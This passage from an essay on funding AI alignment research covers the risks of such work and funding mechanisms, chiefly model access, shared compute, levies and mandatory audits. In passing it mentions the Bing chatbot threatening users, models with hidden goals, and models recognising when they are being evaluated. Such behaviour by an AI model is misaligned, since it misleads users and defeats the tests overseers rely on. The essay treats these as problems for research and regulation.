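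The second risk is a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use RLHF on its Bing chatbot. The chatbot's threats did little harm and made many people aware of the alignment problem, whereas RLHF might have hidden the problem without solving it for stronger models. This argument is uncomfortable for funders because it could justify leaving almost any fault in place. It better supports stating clearly which faults a method fixes and whether the method will still work on more capable systems.

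Third, making a model somewhat safer may persuade a company to release it too early. In a made-up case, a developer gains $10 billion by releasing a model but loses $50 billion if the model causes a disaster. Society, including the developer, gains $30 billion from the release but loses $1 trillion in a disaster.

| Chance of disaster if released | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result | What the developer does |
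|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 billion | −$270 billion | Keeps the model back |
| 10% | +$5 billion | −$70 billion | Releases it |
| 1% | +$9.5 billion | +$20 billion | Releases it |

If a developer is willing to release a model once the risk of disaster falls below 20%, but society should want to wait until it is below 3%, some alignment research can do harm. Research that lowers the risk from 30% to 10% leaves society $70 billion worse off, because the developer releases a model it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues call this a dangerous valley. More alignment research would bring the risk below 3%, and a licence could forbid release until then.

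The fourth danger is a developer or government that wants to do harm. A perfectly obedient AI would help a dictator carry out mass surveillance, so alignment makes such people more dangerous. Research grants can't do much about this. The remedies are mostly to keep powerful models and the chips used to train them away from people likely to misuse them.

Guest and colleagues offer arguments and examples rather than measurements, and they admit that experts disagree about which projects have the best ratio. They also believe that careful funders can avoid most of the harm and that alignment is well worth supporting. Their most practical suggestion is to make applicants explain how a project reduces large risks in particular, and then pay other experts to argue against the explanation. RLHF would have been a hard case for this test in 2017, because its defenders could have correctly described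 it as a first step towards supervising stronger systems, and its critics could have correctly predicted that it would help companies sell chatbots.

### Beyond grants

Some of the neglected work needs a customer, or things that a grant can't buy. Access to models may be the most valuable of these things. An outsider who can examine a model's internal activity can check a company's audit, look for hidden goals and test whether the model recognises that it is being evaluated. Access to usage records would help researchers study another neglected subject, the harm that products do after release.

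At present, access mostly depends on an invitation. AISI has "priority access to top models", and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. An invited investigator has a reason not to offend the company that decides whether to invite them again. The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. This power helps regulators more than academic researchers, unless the Commission appoints those researchers as experts.

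Shared computing power would help researchers test oversight and robustness on open models. Chesterman and Loy mention the pilot of a national AI research resource in the United States, Britain's Isambard-AI and the European Union's shared supercomputers. These serve many kinds of science, so safety researchers have to compete for time on them. The Alignment Project had its own supply of up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon (CIFAR (2025)). At $2 per chip-hour, the full amount would buy about 3.4 million chip-hours, which 1% of OpenAI's chips could provide in a little over eight days. That is enough for useful experiments on small models, but it doesn't help researchers who need to look inside a model that only its developer has.

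Prizes and purchase commitments work only if the funder can recognise success, which was also their weakness in medicine. They could work for a cheaper monitor, or for a method that finds faults planted by an independent team, but not yet for proof that a model has no hidden goals. The main programmes here all pay in advance, and their conditions tend to concern effort. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, Resolution will get $52 million of its grant only if it meets targets for hiring and computing power. Those targets are easy to check, but meeting them doesn't by itself improve safety.

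A levy on AI companies would suit research with no buyer, such as agent foundations or the study of very rare failures. If companies with combined revenues of $100 billion paid 0.5%, the levy would raise $500 million a year, and no company would fall behind its rivals by paying. Companies might respond by cutting their own safety budgets. Letting them deduct what they already spend on safety would prevent that, but it would also encourage them to label more of their post-training work as safety, and the staff counts show how much room they have to do so. None of the large programmes draws on a levy, and the nearest thing for now is a voluntary contribution, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million. Under the "windfall clause" that Guest and colleagues discuss, companies would share only profits above a very high threshold, so it would raise no money until AI had become extraordinarily profitable.

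Governments can also create demand for safety tests by requiring audits. A company that must satisfy an auditor before releasing a model will pay for tests, which gives the people who sell them a reason to improve them. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is one attempt to require such audits. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce serious risks. The Act allowed the European Commission to start enforcing those rules in August 2026. The rules don't always require an outside auditor, but the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply asks for independent evaluation in many cases.

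The research this pays for depends on what auditors have to check. If a company can pass by scoring well on public benchmarks, the money will go to robustness against known attacks and to other faults that are already easy to measure. To direct money to the neglected work, a standard would need tests that a model can't recognise as tests. Until those exist, a strict requirement would either block every release or leave auditors to approve releases by guesswork. A government could start by paying universities and institutes such as AISI to find out which tests predict real behaviour, and by giving them access to enough models to do it. It could then add each test to the audit once it has been shown to work.
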